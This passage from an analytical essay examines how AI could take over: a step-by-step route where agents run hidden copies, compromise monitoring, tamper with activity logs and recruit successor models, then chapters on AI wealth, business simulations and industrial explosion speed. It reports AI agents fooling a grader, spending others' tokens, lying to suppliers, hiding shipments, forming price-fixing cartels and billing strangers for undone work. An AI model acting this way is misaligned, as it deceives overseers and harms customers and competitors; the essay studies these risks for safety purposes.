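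A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict, but both could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace.

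These figures compare each company's progress with its own past, so they don't measure how far one AI system is ahead of its rivals. Two companies that both double their speed could stay level. The same lead in time does matter more when progress is faster. If AI made three years of progress in one, a competitor six months behind would be missing eighteen months of progress at the old rate. But nostalgebraist's comparison suggests that OpenAI was ahead after its speed-up in 2024 and that Anthropic overtook it after its own.

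A company's lead over its rivals doesn't by itself put its AI beyond the company's control. Anthropic's staff, for example, still decide which models to train and can turn them off. For an AI to outgrow the people who could stop it, the extra capability has to serve the AI's purposes instead of theirs.

### Taking over the company first

In August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Cotra described how that could happen. Agents would gain a foothold inside the company that built them, rather than defeat it from outside, and let it keep making better AI.

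The route starts with a group of agents setting up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves that keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months, but the route also assumes that they would try. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Cotra argues that another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents a reason to stay hidden for the long term.

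The agents then compromise the security and monitoring systems that might expose them. This assumes that they can reach all the important systems and that nobody keeps a reliable record elsewhere. The July agents tried a limited version of this. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes their attempts to tamper with activity logs as partially successful. They were trying to fool an automated grader, but people might have relied on the same logs.

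Meanwhile the company keeps training more capable models, and the agents recruit them into the group. Cotra assumes that the new models will share the group's aims, or that the older agents can make them do so. Ensuring this is the problem Agent-4 faces in *AI 2027*. A new model with aims of its own might expose the group or take it over. The July agents recruited well, but nearly all were copies of one model with the same test to pass.

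As AI gets better, employees at an AI company hand over more of their work, until the AIs control the company's operations and the development of its future models. This can only happen if managers keep delegating without an independent check on the results. Competition gives them a reason to, since a company that checks everything by hand will fall behind one that doesn't.

By the end, the group might be able to seize power by force if governments and armed forces rely heavily on the compromised company's systems and have no working alternative. This is the least developed part of the route, and it is where the group would need a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, the group needs only to avoid discovery, because people supply the chips and the electricity.

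Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Rivals and defenders

One objection is that everyone else gets better AI too. A company can use its newest model to look for intruders, and other companies and governments have models of their own. Defenders also have advantages that a hidden group lacks, including legal control of the machines and the freedom to work openly. Gans's model assumes that weaker parties can't form coalitions, which leaves out part of the defenders' strength. Ten defenders, each with a tenth of the attacker's strength, would lose if they fought it one at a time, but they might hold it off together.

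Cotra's route is partly an answer to this. If the intruders are inside the company, the company's best defensive AI may be a copy of one of them, or may run on systems they already control. Nearly all the agents on the July message board joined the attack, and none alerted a human. This is some evidence against the hope that AIs will police each other, although OpenAI had not assigned those agents to guard anything.

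This answer works much less well against outsiders. Controlling OpenAI's monitoring wouldn't give the agents control of Google's models or a government's, and a rival would have strong reason to publicise what it found. To get past rivals, the group would have to be far ahead, stay hidden until it was, or reach a bargain with the rivals' AIs, as happens in *AI 2027*. In the feedback model, getting far ahead is plausible if r is well above 1, because a few months' lead can then become enormous. If r is at or below 1, rivals remain close enough to be an obstacle.

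### Responding to warnings

People may also act before the gap becomes too large. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the internal model and delayed its largest training runs, so commercial pressure doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

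Responding to a warning is difficult because people have to notice it, agree on what it means and persuade competitors to respond as well. OpenAI learned of the wallet incident three months late, and that model wasn't part of a group trying to stay hidden. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

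Agreeing that the industry should slow down doesn't slow it down either. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, as Chan and Huamani report. METR was then midway through the study that found Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. A company that stops can prevent a takeover through its own systems, but it may leave the lead to a less careful competitor. The July response shows that an obvious attack can bring a real pause, but Cotra worries that the next group of agents might not give people anything so obvious to react to.

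### Would the AI trust its own successor?

Gans offers a different reason for hope. People find it hard to control an AI more powerful than they are, and a paperclip AI would have the same difficulty with a more powerful AI that it built.

He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. The paperclip AI starts with no power of its own. If it switches on a power-seeking helper, the helper soon becomes stronger and takes everything, including the wire. The paperclip AI would then lose even the clips it could have made alone, so it leaves the helper switched off. It will use research AIs to find better ways of making clips, because they gain no power directly and would have the same reason not to build a power-seeker. It gets its resources by trade, which leaves people no worse off.

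Gans considers whether the AI could instead give its helper the goal of serving it. He replies that the helper could never be certain its job was finished, so it might keep gathering power just in case. He leaves open the other objection, that an AI might be able to improve itself while keeping its original goal. It would then not need a separate helper, and the danger would return. In a shorter account for the economics site VoxEU, Gans concludes that the greater risk may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to gain power.

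Even if the AI needs a helper, its choice depends on how it values the possible outcomes, as with the seized factory. An AI that values every additional clip equally should switch the helper on even if the helper has only a tiny chance of obeying, provided an obedient helper would let it make vastly more clips. An AI that only needs to fill an order for 1,000 clips, and is already very likely to succeed, should refuse unless the helper is almost certain to obey. Gans's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect restraint from the AI with the fixed order than from the one that always wants more clips, which people have more reason to fear.

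An AI can also become stronger by running more copies of itself, which are more likely to share its goal than a specialised power-seeker it might build. In Cotra's route, the AI doesn't decide whether a stronger successor will exist, because the company will train one anyway. An AI that distrusts its successors then has a reason to interfere with their training, or perhaps to warn people about them.

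## How could money and access become control of markets and infrastructure?

To control the economy, an AI that its developers could no longer switch off would still have to get banks, power companies and ports to do what it wanted, and to keep doing it after people objected. Owning assets, running firms for their owners, having people depend on you, and being able to deny them a service are four different things. Takeover stories often merge them by moving quickly from the AI getting rich or breaking into a system to the AI being in charge.

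### Four kinds of influence

The owner of a company whose warehouses supply a city's supermarkets can sell the company, keep its profits and appoint its managers. But ownership is a legal claim that works because courts and police enforce it. A court can freeze the owner's shares, a government can nationalise the company, and a rival can make the shares worthless by winning the company's customers.

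A manager who runs a company for its owner decides what it buys and where its lorries go, without having put in any money. This can bring a great deal of influence. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, manages more than $10 trillion for its clients. But those clients can move their money elsewhere, and a firm's owners can dismiss a manager, whether it is a person or a piece of software.

The supermarkets depend on the warehouses, so they will accept somewhat higher prices or worse terms. How much they will accept depends on how long their stock would last and how quickly they could switch suppliers. They can ignore most demands if they have three weeks of stock and could arrange another supplier in one, but they will probably give in if their stock lasts a week and a new supplier would take three. Rivals weaken this influence by offering an alternative, and regulators can weaken it by making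 firms keep larger stocks or use several suppliers.

Someone can shut down a service without owning it or working for the company that runs it. A hacker who locks a warehouse's computers can stop its lorries as well as its manager can. But this kind of control is hard to keep for long. Once deliveries stop, the shops look for other suppliers, the owner calls the police, and the government may send soldiers to drive the lorries. An AI that shut down the electricity grid would also shut down its own data centres unless they had a separate supply.

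People can depend on a service without its provider controlling them. A city needs its water company, but the company can't lawfully cut off a mayor it dislikes, and its engineers might refuse to do so. Dependence becomes control when the provider can actually withhold the service and nobody can replace it or order the provider to restore it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a plan of this kind in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses. According to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to become a competitor's wholesaler and dictate its prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan would have worked only while the competitor couldn't buy its drinks elsewhere.

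### From $1 million to $100 trillion

The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. An AI that started with $1 million would have to double its money about 27 times to reach that amount.

| Rate of growth | Time from $1 million to $100 trillion |
|---|---|
| 7 percent a year | About 270 years |
| One doubling a year | 27 years |
| Five doublings a year | A little over 5 years |
| One doubling a month | A little over 2 years |

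The growth rate matters far more than the starting sum. Starting with $1 billion would save an AI only ten doublings, or ten months at the fastest rate in the table.

The first 20 doublings bring the total to about $1 trillion. The last seven are much harder to imagine, because the AI is by then a noticeable part of the economy it is trying to outgrow. In the final month of the fastest case, it would have to gain about $50 trillion, while the world produces about $8 trillion a month. Even if it captured all of that, most of the gain would have to come from existing owners losing their property, investors marking up the value of what the AI held, or an enormous rise in production.

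But an AI could have significant influence with far less than $100 trillion. Fourteen doublings would give it about $16 billion, enough to buy a sizeable power company or a large group of data centres.

### Why the growth slows down

Suppose an agent notices that a share selling for $10.00 is worth $10.10, and that every million shares it buys push the price up by one cent. Its first million shares earn about 9.5 cents each, or $95,000. After ten million shares the price has reached $10.10, so the agent has made $500,000 in all and would gain nothing by buying more. An agent with $10 million to invest therefore makes nearly 1 percent, one with $100 million makes half a percent, and one with $1 billion makes 0.05 percent. An agent with money left over can look for other mispriced shares, but it will already have taken the best opportunities it could find.

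Firms run into similar limits. A vending company puts its first machine in the busiest spot, so later ones have to go where fewer people walk past. An AI can delay these diminishing returns by entering new industries. It can also run more copies of itself, which avoids the shortage of good managers that holds back many human firms, but it still needs customers, premises and suppliers.

Competition from copies of the same model also reduces an AI's profits. If a rival fund runs another copy, that copy detects the cheap share at the same moment. Both bid for it, the price jumps to nearly $10.10, and most of the gain goes to the seller. To keep making unusually high profits, an AI needs something its rivals lack, such as private information or a better model that its developer doesn't sell to anyone else.

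Andon Labs has measured how much competition reduces an AI-run business's earnings. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives three models' average final balances in both versions.

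| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Firms that agree not to undercut each other can keep the profit that competition would take away, but such agreements are fragile. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two rivals were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always bought the cheapest drink, keeping the agreement would have earned Sol 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales, while breaking it would have earned 64 cents a bottle on all of them until the others responded. The three players were different models. Identical copies might compete more fiercely, or they might find it easier to cooperate.

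Some models collude much more readily than others. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Profits will therefore last longer in a market of models like Fable 5 than in one of models like Opus 5.5, unless regulators catch the cartel and fine the companies that own the agents.

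The argument that competition between copies would eliminate profits also depends on each copy working for its own owner. If misaligned copies at rival firms shared a goal of their own, they might help one another against their owners' interests.

### How well does AI run a business?

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026, turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year, which is almost five doublings. If that pace continued, $1 million would become $100 trillion in a little over five years, but one vending machine can sell only so many drinks, however much money its operator has. The score also leaves out the $810 in fees for running the model, which is more than the business started with.

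In the simulation, suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. Several models have cheated. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Models evidently did not need to cheat to succeed, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

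Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Stronger models and better tools made the second phase profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic also had machines in New York and London during that phase, and largely eliminated loss-making weeks as it went on.

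Even in an office, a sheltered place to do business, people could manipulate an AI shopkeeper. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. In April 2026, Andon Labs put one agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and human staff's wages. Andon Labs expects them to become profitable eventually.

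In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. The experiment had cost about $360 in purchases and another $2,800 in fees for running the models. Almost all the models chose to stay idle for most of the time. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices.

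The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is less chaotic. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The rules forbade the models to contact strangers. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, largely through advertising. Its same-day funeral programme business brought in $338, more than any other business, but also lost the most. Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

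Many businesses that people start would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so we can infer little from the test about what these agents could do in a year. Still, the results look very different from those in the simulation. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The model suspected throughout that it was in a test, placed small orders and bargained weakly. But it was the only one of the three models that sold steadily to real customers. Scores in simulated trade are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could build up a fortune.

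### Who signs the lease?

An AI system is not currently a legal person. It can't own shares, sign a lease or hold a bank account in its own name, so a person or a company has to do these things for it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and then handed the business to an agent called Mona. The company still holds the legal obligations while Mona runs the café.

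An agent can get this kind of help without much difficulty. Andon Labs' platform, Pion, supplied each business in the 77-hour test with an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. In September, Andon Labs began opening Pion to outsiders through a waiting list. Without such a platform, an agent would need one person willing to register a company and follow the agent's suggestions, and that person would not have to know that the suggestions came from an AI.

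Some of the resistance currently comes from the models. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, but Neon twice made one up. A form that only requires a date of birth will therefore not stop every agent, though banks usually check identity documents as well.

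Relying on a human owner is also risky for the AI. The person who legally owns the money can take it, and the AI can't sue. It would have to keep that person loyal through pay, deception or threats. Cryptocurrency avoids part of the problem, because anyone who knows a wallet's recovery phrase can spend its contents, as OpenAI's research model did with someone else's test tokens. But a power station bought with cryptocurrency still needs a legal owner.

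A human owner makes the AI easier to stop, because a judge can freeze the company's accounts for fraud or unpaid tax without first proving that an AI is behind it. Private firms can act faster than courts, as the email providers did with Qwen. But courts and firms both need a reason to act. If an AI worked through a thousand companies in different countries, and each paid its taxes and had a human director who freely took the AI's advice, investigators might see nothing illegal in any of them.

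### Breaking in or being put in charge

An AI could control essential services without owning them, either by taking over the computers that run them or by waiting for the owners to put it in charge. The two routes give it different powers.

| Service | What an intruder could do | What an AI in charge could do | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Steal data, run hidden programs, lock customers out | Decide who gets computing power | Cancel its passwords, disconnect machines, rebuild from clean copies |
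| Payments | Send false transfers, halt the system | Decide which customers and payments to block | Freeze accounts, correct the records, use another network |
| Electricity | Cause blackouts, damage equipment | Decide which power stations run and who loses power in a shortage | Send crews to work the switches by hand |
| Logistics | Misdirect or delay goods | Choose suppliers, routes and priorities | Phone drivers, switch to other carriers |

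Breaking into computer networks is getting easier. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) implies that the strongest models, with their safeguards off, can break into a well-protected company network without human help if nobody is actively defending it.

An intruder keeps access to a system only until the owner notices and removes it, and the owner controls the building, has legal authority and can disconnect the cables. Suppose each owner has an independent 5 percent chance every month of removing the intruder. A single intrusion would then have a 54 percent chance of lasting a year, and an AI that needed to hold ten such systems for a year would have about a 0.2 percent chance of keeping them all.

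That calculation treats each discovery as independent, but one discovery would prompt other owners to check their own systems, making the AI more likely to be found. However, if all ten companies relied on one security firm and the AI controlled that firm's software, it might stay hidden in all of them. It might also break back in after being expelled.

Brief access to infrastructure is far more useful for sabotage than for control. An hour inside a grid's control system could be enough to black out a city. Running that grid for the AI's own purposes would take years of fuel deliveries, repairs and spare parts, and the people who provide these could stop once they learned they were working for an AI. An AI in a weak position would gain little from a blackout, except perhaps as a threat or a distraction.

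An AI doesn't have to hide if the owners of a service have put it in charge. They pay for its computing power, give it new passwords when the old ones expire, and restore its access after a fault. The AIs in *AI 2027* gain most of their power this way. The owners keep the right to dismiss the AI, but that right becomes hard to use if the service can't run without the AI. A power company that still has a trained control-room staff could return to manual operation within hours. One that dismissed them years ago might need months to train replacements, and would have to leave the AI in charge until then.

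Owners can preserve their freedom to switch by keeping trained staff, practising without the AI and having a second supplier ready. The second supplier helps much less if it uses the same model, since a fault or hidden goal would probably be in both suppliers' systems. These precautions cost money, and a company that skips them can charge its customers less. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every company to take the precautions, as they already require banks to hold reserves against losses.

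## How fast could machines take over physical production?

An AI that runs an electricity grid for its owners still needs people to repair the lines. The fifth of the six claims requires the AI to manage without people, which it could do only if machines did the physical work, including making more machines.

Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which machines build machines and factories, which then build more of both. They describe its speed by its doubling time, which is how long the stock of machines takes to double. People would hardly have time to react if the doubling time were a few weeks, but would have many chances to if it were several years.

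The two most detailed estimates are *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which is backed by his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Both assume an AI that can already do the thinking that factories need, and both estimate an initial doubling time of about a year.

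### Three stages

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Data on physical tasks are also expensive to collect.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI watches what they do, gives them advice and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from better individual workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move to manual jobs after AI replaces them. These multiply to 12, which they round down.

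The factor of three looks high. It comes from the gap between top and average firms, but top firms may also have better locations or more pricing power, which AI advice can't give to everyone. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more out of its inputs than an average plant, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants. The factor of three may be based on a different measure of productivity. Also, twice as many workers won't produce twice as much without more machines, steel and electricity.

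This gain happens only once, so an error in estimating it matters less than it seems to. If AI direction tripled output instead of raising it tenfold, the machines would need fewer than two extra doublings to make up the difference.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines. Together, the factories and machines can reproduce the whole system, so no single robot has to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought thinks doubling would take about a year once robots could do all the work, and less as robots became cheaper to make.

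The third stage uses very small machines, because small things are generally faster to build than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. From these examples, Forethought suggests days or weeks as the limit on doubling time for machines that could rebuild a modern economy. But fruit flies only make more fruit flies, while these machines would also have to stop copying themselves and build larger, more complicated things, guided by built-in rules or an AI's instructions. The biological examples show that matter can reproduce this quickly, but they don't show that anyone can design a machine that both copies itself and builds other things. Bostrom's four phases rely on something like this stage, but *AI 2027* doesn't.

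### Two routes to one year

Davidson and Hadshar reach their one-year figure in two ways. The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new factories a year, the stock of factories can double in a year.

Forethought gives U.S. manufacturing output in 2022 as "$2.6bn" and manufacturing's physical capital as "$5.4bn", but both figures should be in trillions. Manufacturers added $2.67 trillion of value that year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts the capital of all private American businesses at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a believable share for manufacturing. The misprint doesn't change the result, because both numbers are too small by the same factor. Dividing 5.4 by 2.67 gives a doubling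 time of about two years.

Accounting for wages and factory construction time would lengthen this doubling time, but Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than compensate. They also think very capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

The calculation assumes that everything manufacturers make could become new factories. Machinery accounted for only $141 billion, or about 5 percent, of the $2.9 trillion in value that American manufacturers added in 2025, according to Thomas in *U.S. Production*, a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Food, drink and tobacco accounted for twice as much, and factories built for those products can't make machinery. The estimate therefore describes an economy that has already switched to making machines.

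The second route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

This is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the factory makes robots for perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would mean paying for new factories within that year. Building those factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, and cheap AI labour might then halve the cost of each robot, which would again give a doubling time of about a year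 or less.

They put less weight on this second route. Another difficulty is that a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while workers are scarce. Once robots are plentiful, their labour becomes cheap, and the materials and electricity they need become more expensive. The note's appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is more cautious than the main text.

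### An economy with one product

Binder tries to avoid these difficulties by working out what each industry needs from every other. He uses a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann, which is easiest to follow in an economy that makes only one good. That good serves as raw material, machinery and everything people consume.

Suppose that making one unit of output uses up a units as inputs and requires k units of capital, and that a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. If people consume nothing, everything left over becomes new capital, and the economy grows at the rate

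g = (1 − a − dk) / k.

Suppose half of output is used up as inputs, so a is 0.5, and each unit of yearly output needs 0.6 units of capital, of which 7 percent wears out every year. Replacing worn-out capital takes 0.07 × 0.6, or 0.042. That leaves a surplus of 0.458, and dividing it by 0.6 gives a growth rate of about 76 percent a year. If new machines immediately start helping to make others, the economy doubles in 11 months. If people consume half the surplus, the growth rate halves and doubling takes 22 months.

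Modern economies have machines roughly this productive but take decades to double. Binder attributes this to a shortage of workers. A country that built twice as many factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots can do the work, factories can build the robots needed to staff new factories.

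In the full model, a and k become large tables. One entry gives the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars, and another gives the machine tools that a car plant must own. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such input-output tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Growth in this model also depends on the mix of industries, because extra steel is useless without the machines to shape it. Von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that lets every industry grow at the same, highest possible rate.

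Binder applied this to the American government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. In the fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery make up about 37 percent of output, compared with 6 percent now. The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 of the industries and adds one for robots and one for computing. It assumes that factories run around the clock except for ordinary maintenance, and it adds the complications one at a time.

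| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming nearly half the surplus | 0.32 | 26 months |

Less detailed data from other rich countries give similar results. If labour were free and factories ran their present hours, the doubling time would be about a year in France and just under two years in Germany.

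In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, with factories running around the clock. Binder writes that such a rise wouldn't slow growth significantly, which understates the effect. Doubling in 18 months is still extremely fast compared with any economy today, but the difference would matter to anyone trying to react.

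He also thinks the table's estimates may be too slow, since they are based on robots working in factories designed for people. In the third part of the series, he removes offices and other things that only human workers need, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and lets some industries return to production methods from as far back as 1947. Those methods needed more workers but less machinery, which makes sense when labour is cheap. His central estimate then falls to between four and eight months, though several of the changes rest on uncertain figures.

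All this assumes an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. He expects such an AI to be able to operate robots too, because jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the machinery isn't the main obstacle. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is some evidence for his view, but repairing a blast furnace is much harder. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

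### How many robots to start with?

We can't work out when machines would outnumber people from a doubling time alone. Ten million robots would become about 10 billion after ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubled every year. But robots should get cheaper as factories gain experience in making them, so growth would speed up. Forethought estimates from data on other products that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. The figure for the American economy as a whole is three doublings.

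If the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the tenth takes six weeks. The ten doublings take about 5.4 years in total. They would take 7.5 years if the growth rate doubled after every fifth doubling, and about two years if it doubled after every one.

| Robots at the start | Time to 10 billion at a constant rate | Time if the rate doubles after every third doubling |
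|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 100,000 | 17 years | 5.9 years |

Starting with a hundredth as many robots adds nearly seven years if the growth rate is constant, but only about six months if it accelerates, because the later doublings are so quick. If the doubling time kept shrinking this way, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so the shrinking must stop at some point. The bottom row is also unrealistic because a hundred thousand robots could not run all the mines, mills and power stations needed to make more robots. The first several million would have to come from factories with human staff.

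In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate growth with human engineers and managers in charge, and mostly set aside robots that build robots. In 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, and production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because so few are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, a much older product whose output takes about eight years to double.

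They used wartime production to estimate what a sudden rise in demand could do. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, a similar increase would bring production to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

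Their study of factories and parts gives lower numbers. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The simple humanoid in their calculation needs six of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, only enough for 500,000 robots even if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gears each robot needs.

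Denain and Rivière think gear makers could expand a great deal, because the work needs neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. If production reached the plausible range, the world would have its first 10 million humanoids about three or four years after the surge in demand. Growing from there to 10 billion would take another 5.4 or 10 years.

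Binder's model of the change from today's economy, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives similar results. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Energy production grows more slowly, because energy is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. With realistic construction delays and saving, it takes four to five years to double for the first time and a little over two more to double again. So an economy that could eventually double every year would grow far more slowly in its first few years, while it builds the machines needed to make other machines.

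### Waiting for chips and transformers

Buyers with a great deal of money were already waiting for equipment in 2026. Asianet Newsable's November report on the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook lists grid connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the limits on data centre growth. Android Authority reported in December that the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of memory capacity.

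Binder's faster estimates in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* include the time it takes to build a turbine or a transformer, but not the years a customer may wait in the queue. He reasons that the queue depends on how many orders came first, and that manufacturers can shorten it by expanding.

This makes sense for an economy that is already growing quickly, but the manufacturers have to expand first, and some of the equipment they need will have a waiting list too. They also have to believe that demand will last. Wartime production fell sharply as soon as governments stopped ordering, and a transformer maker that has been through a bust may prefer to keep customers waiting rather than risk building a factory that ends up idle.

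The one-good economy shows what waiting does to growth. Suppose each new machine has to wait L years before it starts work. The machines that begin today were made L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so the growth rate must satisfy

g = 0.76 × e^(−gL).

A one-year wait for equipment lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, and a three-year wait lengthens it to about 27. Most equipment arrives in far less than three years, so even bad delays would slow growth to a doubling every two years or so, rather than every few decades. The shortages of 2026 are good evidence against a sudden start, but they don't rule out very fast growth later.

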